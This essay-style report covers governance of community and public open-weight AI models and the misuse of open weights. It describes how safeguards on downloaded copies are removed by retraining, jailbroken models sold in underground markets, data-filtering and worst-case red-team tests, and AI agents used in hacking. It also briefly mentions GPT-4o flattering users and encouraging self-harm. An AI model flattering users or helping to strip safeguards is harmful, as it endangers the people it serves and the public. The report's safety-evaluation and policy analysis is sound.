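Public institutions can pay for hardware that volunteers can't afford. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Taxpayers fund the model but don't vote on it, and the project team decided how to handle opted-out websites and abusive text. Outsiders can examine those decisions and make their own versions of the model. The canton of Ticino made one to translate confidential documents, and it translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

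When several public bodies work together, they often settle who does what before the work begins. Ten German organisations built OpenGPT-X under a grant agreement that gave each a set of tasks. At AI Singapore, which develops the SEA-LION models within a university, most outside contributions require a contract. Such arrangements make it hard for a newcomer to take over a project or even to help with it.

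A government that pays for the model may try to control it. Tan and colleagues favour public institutions but accept that capture is a valid concern. They reply that some public bodies, such as the physics laboratory CERN, have resisted capture, and they cite proposals for several countries to build models jointly, as European countries did with Airbus aircraft. Joint ownership would help, because no single government could close the project by cutting its funding. CERN is a less reassuring comparison, because ministers have far more reason to care how a popular chatbot describes them than to interfere with particle physics.

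OLMo instead depends on a nonprofit laboratory, Ai2, which decides what goes into the model, runs the training and publishes the results. Ai2 relies heavily on donors and partners, which the interviewers describe as a form of "soft power" over the project. Users who dislike a decision can't outvote Ai2's managers, but they can complain or build their own version, and Ai2 has published enough material for them to do that properly.

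A federation is meant to reduce the number of things its members have to agree on. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is setting one up. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a plan for institutions in many countries to train one base model together, with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as chief science adviser. Each participant keeps its data on its own machines and sends only weights to the others. It can then fine-tune its own version to suit local values without changing the shared model, so two countries that disagree about blasphemy, for example, would not have to settle the matter.

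Participants would still have to agree on the base model. A board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" will govern the project, so a small university that contributes a little computing power may have no seat. The AI Alliance's nonprofit will host the platform and the models built with it. The board can't inspect a participant's private text for propaganda or hidden triggers.

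Tapestry is at an early stage. About 30 people attended its first planning workshop in May, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports the first result, from 1 September 2026, when four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. That tested the technology, but the federation will face a harder test when two large members want different things from the same base model.

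### Bittensor's three keys

Token networks are meant to work without a sponsor. Bittensor, where Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, consists of many projects called subnets. Each has an owner and its own token, which people buy with the network's main currency, TAO. The network regularly creates new currency and shares it among the subnets, so the buyers of its tokens in effect pay for the work, which participants do on their own computers.

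Holders of these tokens have no vote on the network's rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, developers removed a senate formed by the largest stakeholders. Software upgrades and other privileged changes now go through the "Triumvirate", a shared account whose three keys all belong to the Opentensor Foundation.

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, attacked this arrangement when he took his company out of the network on 9 April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his claim that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled the Triumvirate and changed the network whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending payments to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it.

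The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied most of this the next day. He said he had no power to suspend payments. He also said he had sold some tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not answer the charge that he controlled the three keys.

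Outsiders can't easily tell which man is right about the details. Bittensor's own documentation supports Dare's main complaint by confirming that three keyholders run the upgrades, but it does not show that Steeves controls the other keyholders. Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, and TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying "Not much will change". In his defence, he said the sales had changed Covenant's payments only in the way that anyone's sales do. But the network pays projects according to the price of their tokens, so a rich investor can cut a project's income by selling its tokens, without holding any office.

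In July, Bittensor opened subnet ownership to challenge. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that people can lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, who slowly gains a score called conviction. Once a subnet was a year old and the total conviction passed 10% of its tokens, the leading candidate became the owner. An August upgrade changed how the network counted those tokens and accidentally made takeovers cheaper. *Conviction Normalization* (Bittensor, 2026) describes the correction later that month, which requires one candidate alone to hold more than 18% and to have more conviction than the current owner.

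Bittensor calculated what it would cost under the new rule to take over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median was 3,915 TAO, or about $1 million at $262 per TAO, the price it fell to after Covenant left. Five subnets would cost less than 1,000 TAO. An alert owner can prevent a takeover, because the owner's locked tokens count at once, while a challenger's take about 43 days to gain most of their weight. An owner who is short of money is in more danger. A company could take over a community's training project by buying it, but it would gain no power over weights the project had already published.

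The keyholders have more power than any subnet owner because they sign the upgrades. In two months, those upgrades set three different rules for who could own a project.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would give others a say. Up to 20 approved people could make proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree for a proposal to advance. Up to 32 reviewers, chosen for their large stakes or the price of their subnets, would then have a day or two to respond, and the change would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it. This would be a real check on the Triumvirate, but the reviewers would be the network's richest participants and could not make proposals themselves. The plan was not in operation in August, and Bittensor's *Releases* does not list its launch among the upgrades up to October.

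| Project | Who has the last word | Who pays | Who holds the training hardware | Who controls the official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Hugging Face's chief scientific officer | French state and Hugging Face | French public supercomputer | Hugging Face |
| EleutherAI | Core team | Donors and partners | Partners, including public laboratories | Core team |
| Apertus | The public institutions behind it | Swiss taxpayers | National supercomputing centre | Project team |
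| OLMo | Ai2 | Donors and partners | Ai2 and its partners | Ai2 |
| Project Tapestry | Planned board of major contributors | Participating organisations | Each participant | AI Alliance's nonprofit |
| Bittensor | Three keyholders | Buyers of tokens | Each participant | Keyholders for the network; owners for subnets |

### Ten thousand volunteers and one firm

None of these projects lets all its contributors vote on the model. Suppose one did, with votes in proportion to the computing power each contributor lends. If 10,000 volunteers each lent one unit and a firm lent 10,001, the firm would have 10,001 of the 20,001 votes and win every time. It could choose the data, rewrite the rules of behaviour and decide never to publish another version, even though the volunteers supplied almost half the computing power.

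If each member has one vote, the firm has one vote in 10,001. But on a computer network, votes belong to accounts, and the firm can open as many accounts as it likes. This is called a Sybil attack. Even if every account has to contribute a unit of computing power, the firm can divide its machines among 10,001 accounts and outvote the other 10,000 members by one.

Compromises between the two systems have the same weakness. A network could give each account votes equal to the square root of its contribution, or it could count only the first 100 units of each contribution. The volunteers have 10,000 votes under all four rules.

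| Rule | Firm's votes with one account | Accounts it needs to win | Firm's votes after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| Votes by contribution | 10,001 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Square root of contribution | 100 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| Contribution up to 100 units | 100 | 101 | 10,001 |

A network that can't tell people apart has to choose between favouring small contributors and discouraging fake accounts. Let f(x) be the number of votes for a contribution of x units. To favour small contributors, a rule has to give fewer votes per unit as the contribution grows, so f(x)/x must fall as x rises. Then f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a + b), so anyone can gain votes by splitting a contribution between two accounts.

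The network could check passports to make fake members harder to create, but this would also produce a list of names that a government could demand. Some volunteers might join because they don't want to be on such a list. BigScience could rely partly on universities and employers to confirm its volunteers' identities, which is harder for a network that pays strangers. Bittensor's plan limits subnet owners to one reviewing seat per key, but one person can hold several keys.

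Low turnout makes capture easier. If volunteers voted at the same rate as members are active on SpeakLeash's chat server, about 280 of the 10,000 would vote. The firm could then win a vote weighted by contribution with 281 units instead of 10,001. Real training runs are also small enough for a firm to dominate. Covenant-72B never had more than 20 participants in a round, each with at least eight top-end chips. At about $50 an hour for each set of eight, a firm could have supplied more than half the computing power of such a run for around $25,000 a day. This risk is a good reason not to give participants votes in proportion to their work, and Covenant AI did not do so.

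Long's network would divide ownership according to computing power, and he concedes that those with more of it would have more influence. He argues that power would still be less concentrated than it is now, because many contributors together could have more computing power than any single company. Perhaps they could, but a company would only need to outweigh the members who vote.

A better design would require two majorities, one of verified members and one of contributed computing power. The firm in the example and the volunteers could then each block a proposal, but neither could pass one alone. This is probably the right arrangement for publishing weights, since the model stays private if they disagree. It works badly for urgent repairs, which one hostile party could hold up, so the community would need a small group with limited emergency powers. Anyone who votes or holds such powers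 may also take on some legal responsibility for the results.

Even a perfect voting system leaves the firm with influence. It can threaten to withdraw its machines, which would double the training time, and it can hire the engineers who understand the code. Several BigScience contributors later took methods from the project to Mistral and Cohere. This was legitimate, but a volunteer community can't easily match the salaries such companies offer.

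### Leaving with a copy

Members who lose a vote can download the weights and leave. This protects them from capture, and it also limits what the community can decide. If members vote to forbid the use of their model for police surveillance, a police force that already has a copy can carry on using it. They can refuse to help, and they can sue if the licence gives them grounds. Otherwise their decision affects only the official version and the next one. (A network whose members never receive the full weights could enforce such a vote, but then nobody could leave with the model.)

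Supporters of open source reply that the right to leave keeps leaders accountable. If the leaders behave badly enough, contributors can start a fork and take the users with them. This has happened in software, including with Redis, a widely used database. In March 2024, the company behind Redis dropped its open-source licence. About a week later, the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis brought back an open-source licence in May 2025.

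The threat works less well for AI models because a copied model will soon be out of date, and replacing it takes data, engineers and a great many chips. A group that copies a database, by contrast, has the whole product, and its programmers can improve it on ordinary computers.

How well the threat works therefore depends on what the dispute is about. Fine-tuning is cheap, so leaders who impose an unpopular rule on the model's behaviour can expect someone to publish a version without it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Leaders who neglect the next version have less to fear, because training a successor takes far more computing power. In the example, the 10,000 volunteers could credibly threaten to leave the firm and train a successor themselves, because they own half the hardware. The run would take them about 120 days, instead of 60 with the firm. The BigScience volunteers could have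 taken BLOOM with them, but they would have had no computer on which to train a successor.

A fork also needs people. Research that the interviewers cite found that developers on Hugging Face gather around a new model at release and soon move on to newer ones. Long-lived software projects have contributors who have worked on the same code for years and might follow one another to a fork. A model has mostly users, who will probably switch to whichever model is best that month. Rival developers therefore put some pressure on a model's leaders, but they would do so even without a right to fork.

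Covenant's departure from Bittensor is the closest thing AI has to a test of this argument. The company left with its reputation and a finished model, and TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* presents the new ownership rules as a response to the dispute and describes how Steeves argued for them on a community call. He objected that a subnet's owner could walk away and still collect 18% of its payments. The departure did enough damage to get the leaders' attention, but they still chose which problem to fix. Their reform made it easier to replace an owner who leaves and did nothing about the three keys that Dare had complained about.

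Valkey's success also depended on large companies that wanted an alternative to Redis. Kostakis and Tympas (2025) describe a similar, older history in *AI as commons*. Volunteers built much of GNU/Linux hoping to spread power more evenly, and the largest technology companies then built their businesses on it. A community that forks a model with a cloud company's money may escape the original developer's control but come under the cloud company's.

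### Building on a company's model

Most communities avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from a company's weights, and so do many governments. The CNAS index of government-backed AI projects covered 184 of them by June 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that 25 of the roughly 63 model projects name an existing model as their base, and that 14 of those use Llama. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the people who compiled the index, gives examples:

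| Base model | Company | National projects that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), TAIDE (Taiwan), Krikri (Greece), Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), Latam-GPT (Chile) |
| Mistral | Mistral, France | PLLuM (Poland), BgGPT (Bulgaria), Danish Foundation Models |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | K2-Think (United Arab Emirates), SEA-LION (Singapore) |

These projects have some real control. The Greek developers decide which Greek texts to add and how Krikri should answer, and Meta can't take away the weights they already have. But Meta chose the original data and the design, and its licence requires developers to include "Llama" in the names of their own models. The largest users also need a special licence.

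Governments that built on Llama have no say in what Meta does next, which became a practical problem in 2026. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's new Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", because safety reviews had found high-risk chemical and biological abilities in the model before the company added safeguards. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. The governments could keep using an ageing model, switch to another company's, or train their own.

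Switching is easier if the community prepares for it. AI Singapore has built SEA-LION on several companies' models. It found that Google's Gemma handled South-East Asian languages better, while Llama worked with more of the software that other developers use. A project that keeps its own texts, examples and tests can apply them to a new base within weeks or months, though it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and check for new biases. Being ready to switch is probably the best protection for a group that can't afford pretraining, as long as at least one company keeps publishing good weights.

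More governments are now paying for AI models that don't depend on foreign companies. The CNAS index listed 21 national models trained from scratch by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, and all are far behind the leading models. One of the largest, South Korea's A.X K1, has 519 billion. A group led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. At late-November rental prices, that much computing would cost between $12 million and $19 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The project doesn't depend on Meta or Alibaba, but SK Telecom supplied the chips and leads the work, so a Korean company now has much of the power that a foreign one would have had.

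A community with a narrow purpose can keep more control. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days, according to Kostakis and Tympas. It bought its own chips at half price and trained its speech model locally with open-source tools. It also sets the licence for the recordings, so it controls its data, hardware and rules. None of the larger projects controls all three. Te Hiku could afford the whole project because recognising speech in one language takes far less computing power than answering questions on any subject.

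## Misuse when safeguards cannot be enforced on copies

A community that publishes a general model gives it to everybody, including people it would never have accepted as members. Criminals may find such a model very useful if it can find flaws in software or troubleshoot laboratory work, whereas they would have little use for one that only transcribes Māori speech. The community cannot fix other people's copies later, so any safeguards have to be ready before release.

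### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of use, filter requests, close accounts and return to an earlier version of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

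With enough effort, anyone who has a copy of a model can remove its safeguards. Developers can only try to make this slow and expensive.

| Defence | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Host applies them to every request | User can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | Host can spot an abuser and exclude him | Nobody else sees the use |
| Fixes and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who adopt the new version |
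| Trained refusals | Host can repair them when they fail | Weak |
| Knowledge left out of training | Lasts | Lasts until someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Tamper-resistant training | Seldom needed | Makes removal harder, so far only modestly |
| Worst-case testing | Helps the host decide what to offer and to whom | Helps only before publication |

Safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell custom models, hacking services and "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards no longer work. A host also sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

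### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers have mostly tried to add lasting safeguards after pretraining. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker who retrains the model, then adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. Circuit breaking, a related technique, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies in which further training undid such defences within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. They suspect that the defences change the model's behaviour only superficially and leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. Perplexity's R1 1776 fits this explanation, since its old refusals came back when the company rounded the weights.

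O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried removing the dangerous text before pretraining so that the model would never learn it. Their filter first searched each document for terms that a Llama model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Around 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

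The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall.

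The team then trained the models further on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge. This matters to a community because most of its members will fine-tune the model for harmless reasons and would not want to remove its safeguards by accident.

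The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $235 at late November 2026 rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That would stop most individuals, but not a state or a group with a rich backer and a few trained biologists.

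Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, even though they had not been trained on the subject. An AI agent with a search tool could look up the missing information itself. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, and combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. The added risk is smaller because someone who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help.

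Filtering seems to suit some dangers much better than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with virology but not to be abusive. Hacking is even harder to filter, because people who defend software and people who attack it use much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A filter strict enough to remove all knowledge of security flaws might also make the model bad at programming.

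### Results since Deep Ignorance

The filtered models were small, had not been trained as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size, so it was unclear whether the method would work at larger scales. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers mildly encouraging evidence from models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The researchers trained models with between 35 million and 3 billion weights, without viral proteins in the training data. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and restoring the missing ability was harder in larger models. The researchers still call robust safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

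Another improvement is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford, cited in *DETER* (2026), found that this gave a better balance between the knowledge a model loses and the knowledge it keeps, and that the benefit grew with scale. *DETER* investigates whether developers could use the dangerous text during pretraining to make the model harder to retrain on that subject later. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but it failed and in some cases even raised the models' scores.

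Industry results have been less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it gave several biology datasets about half their usual weight. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full amount. This suggests that partial reductions achieve little. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can presumably learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. Casper and colleagues complain that companies rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

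### Testing the worst version

Most developers test the safety of an open model by counting how often it refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, object that a determined attacker will not use the version that refuses. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they acted as the attacker, making a version that almost never refused and then training it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

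They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

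The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model still lacked general skills such as managing its time, and it tended to abandon promising approaches too early. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision, so the evaluation was not independent. The method is still much better than counting refusals, and any developer planning to publish a capable model ought to copy it. The card's conclusions about gpt-oss help little in judging the far stronger open models of late 2026.

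### Why a community has to agree first

A community that wants to keep dangerous biology out of its model has to decide before pretraining to filter it from the data. Adding the filter later means repeating the run, which would cost around $1.6 million for a model like Covenant-72B. If the community had already published the unfiltered version, that version would remain in circulation.

Members will find it hard to agree on a filter because it affects everyone. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents that a member who works on vaccines may want to keep. A filter that works well on English could also miss the same facts in many of the 1,811 languages that Apertus covers. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering.

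Secrecy is awkward for a project committed to openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents that the filter had removed, as a precaution. A community that did the same would ask its members to trust a list of exclusions they could not inspect, and political censorship could enter a model this way. The community could let a few elected reviewers with relevant expertise see the removed documents and tell members what kinds of material they contain. That would not satisfy everyone, but it is safer than publishing a collection of the most dangerous text on the web.

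Whether a community can enforce a filter on training data also depends on how it trains the model. In a federation such as Project Tapestry, each participant keeps its own text private, so one of them could include text the others had agreed to leave out. Nobody could have enforced a filter in the Teutonic-I contest, where entrants trained however they liked.

Thorough worst-case testing could double the cost of a community's model, because the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker is about what it cost to train Covenant-72B. A government institute might do the testing for free, but then the community would depend on a state for advice on whether to publish.

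Publishing intermediate versions throughout training makes it harder for a government to block the final release, but it also puts weights into circulation before anyone has tested them. A sensible compromise would be to publish early versions freely while they are plainly weaker than models people can already download, then stop publishing and test once they are not. The members should agree on that threshold, and on which test results would lead them to withhold the model, before training begins, because people who have spent a year and a large grant on a model will find it hard to vote against releasing it.

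### What Kimi K3 could do in tests

The best public evidence on a leading open-weight model is a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They released it on 23 July 2026, after Moonshot had launched the model as a hosted service but four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

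In one exercise, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

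Kimi was therefore well behind the leaders. But the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might well get more help from Kimi than from the public version of a stronger American model.

One success in ten is also more worrying if the attacker can fail without consequence and try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten runs are too few to establish the rate, though, and a real company would have more chances to notice an intruder who kept trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi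 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

### What attackers have done

Real attacks increased that autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed ready-made attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals had designed this kind of software to test their clients' defences. The most prominent example, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in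 October.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. He said many groups made do with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

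These accounts show that criminals use open-weight models and that some of their attacks work, but not how many attacks would have failed without open weights. The NCSC mentioned open models together with resold access to closed ones, and gave no figures for either. The rise came soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, but Loui was talking about older models, and what changed may have been the attack software. Misuse has also been observed outside hacking. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

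The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. They are right that waiting for evidence of such misuse could be disastrous. But the ability to answer virology questions is far from enough to build a working weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

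### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a criminal can already download a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, a second model of the same quality adds almost no marginal risk. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

How much Kimi K3 helps an attacker depends on what it is compared with. It adds a great deal over a search engine, and it completes six more steps of a 32-step attack than GLM-5.2. It may add no ability over closed models, but it may still give attackers more reliable access, because nobody can close their accounts.

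A model can also add harm by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives attackers no new abilities. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Suppose an AI agent succeeds half as often as a human hacker but costs a tenth as much per attempt. On the same budget, an attacker using the agent can make ten times as many attempts and expect five times as many successes.

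Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it is no more than 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. After ten releases that each obey the rule, the best available model could be 63% more dangerous than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk, meaning the total harm a model could do regardless of what else exists. In August 2025, OpenAI's retrained model could not finish any of the company's simulated network attacks unaided. Less than a year later, an open-weight model finished one in a different exercise. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests how fast the baseline moves.

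Most communities would add little marginal risk by releasing a model. A group that trains a model like Covenant-72B from scratch adds very little danger because anyone can already download Kimi K3. The risk would be greater if the group started from Kimi and made it much better at something dangerous, for example by training it on security exercises or laboratory data. The group might then publish the most dangerous open model in that field without having built a leading general model.

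### Do open models help defenders more?

In their open letter of July 2026, which appeared while officials were discussing bans on Chinese models, the companies concede that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, according to the copy Nvidia published. They argue that defenders nevertheless need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses, and that many outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, whereas a few closed ones create single points of failure. CrowdStrike signed the letter, opposing restrictions even though it sees criminals use open models. Google and OpenAI had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

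Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good" and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. But he stressed that nobody can withdraw published weights or easily monitor their use. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and gave biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt, and most community models would probably fall into this group.

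Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, servers or software on which open models run, and Anthropic competes with those models. Mishcon de Reya criticises Amodei's concern about China as an argument over which state should have powerful AI, and says it "is not a safety argument". The criticism is fair on that point, but it does not address his points about irreversible release and biology, which apply to models from any country.

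The letter makes a reasonable case on hacking. Hugging Face made progress in investigating a break-in at the company only after it turned to an open model. Closed models are not automatically safe either. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. The NCSC itself had forecast, in an earlier assessment of the years to 2027, that capable open models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. For now the balance seems to favour attackers. David Chismon, a senior official at the agency, argued in September that automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders could still catch up, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day.

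Amodei is more persuasive on biology, because nobody can make people immune to a disease overnight. If a model could seriously help a novice start an epidemic, its help to vaccine researchers would do little to offset that danger. A community could reasonably be permissive about releasing models with programming ability but very strict about releasing models with virology skills.

### Releasing in stages, or never releasing

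Staged release is a compromise between hosting a model forever and publishing it immediately. The developer first gives limited access to testers or customers, watches for unexpected uses, and improves the safeguards or changes its plans before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose basing each model's openness on its demonstrated safety, so that developers would publish a model fully only if they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks. But some risks depend on what strangers will do with the model years later, which no developer can demonstrate in advance.

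Kimi K3 went through a brief version of this process. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service about eleven days before the planned release of the weights, and the two institutes published their results in the interval. The weights still came out in July. A waiting period protects people only if the developer is prepared to act on bad results, and a community could write that into its rules by requiring a second vote after testing. But waiting also leaves time for an order like the one Anthropic received in June, which could end the project before anybody had a copy. The community could reduce that risk by keeping the waiting period short and storing encrypted copies with members in several countries who could unlock them only together.

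Long's unextractable model would never be published in full. Since nobody could copy it whole, its owners would control the safeguards collectively, which he claims would reduce misuse. The network could also fix a fault for every user at once, as a company can. If engineers could build such a model, this would be a real advantage, especially in biology.

Such a network would still lack some of the controls a host has. A company can close an abuser's account in minutes, while a network would need rules on who may do so and a way to see what users ask, and many members would dislike that monitoring. A banned customer could also buy access credentials from another member. Contributors earn money from use, so they would have a reason to overlook profitable abuse. The network would do little to reduce misuse as long as the attackers it turned away could download Kimi K3 instead.

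## Content moderation without a central operator

Most content moderation deals with everyday harms, such as harassment, hate speech and sexual images of people who never agreed to them, rather than with hacking or biological weapons. The company behind a chatbot publishes usage rules and uses classifiers to check questions and answers against them. Users can report bad answers, and staff can close the accounts of people who keep breaking the rules.

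All of this depends on the company's servers and accounts, so it does not apply to a downloaded copy, and neither do a host's safeguards against misuse. A community that publishes its weights can therefore moderate only the copies it runs itself. Anyone who wants to moderate the other copies has to work through the companies that people rely on to find a model, run it, pay for it or share its output.

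| Party | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Remove or hide a model, require a login, switch off its online demo | Copies that people already have |
| Commercial host | Filter questions and answers, ban customers | Models on other people's machines |
| Application maker | Limit what its app does, check ages, handle complaints | People who use the model without the app |
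| Payment company | Refuse to serve a hub, host or app until it changes its rules | Free services and those that take other forms of payment |
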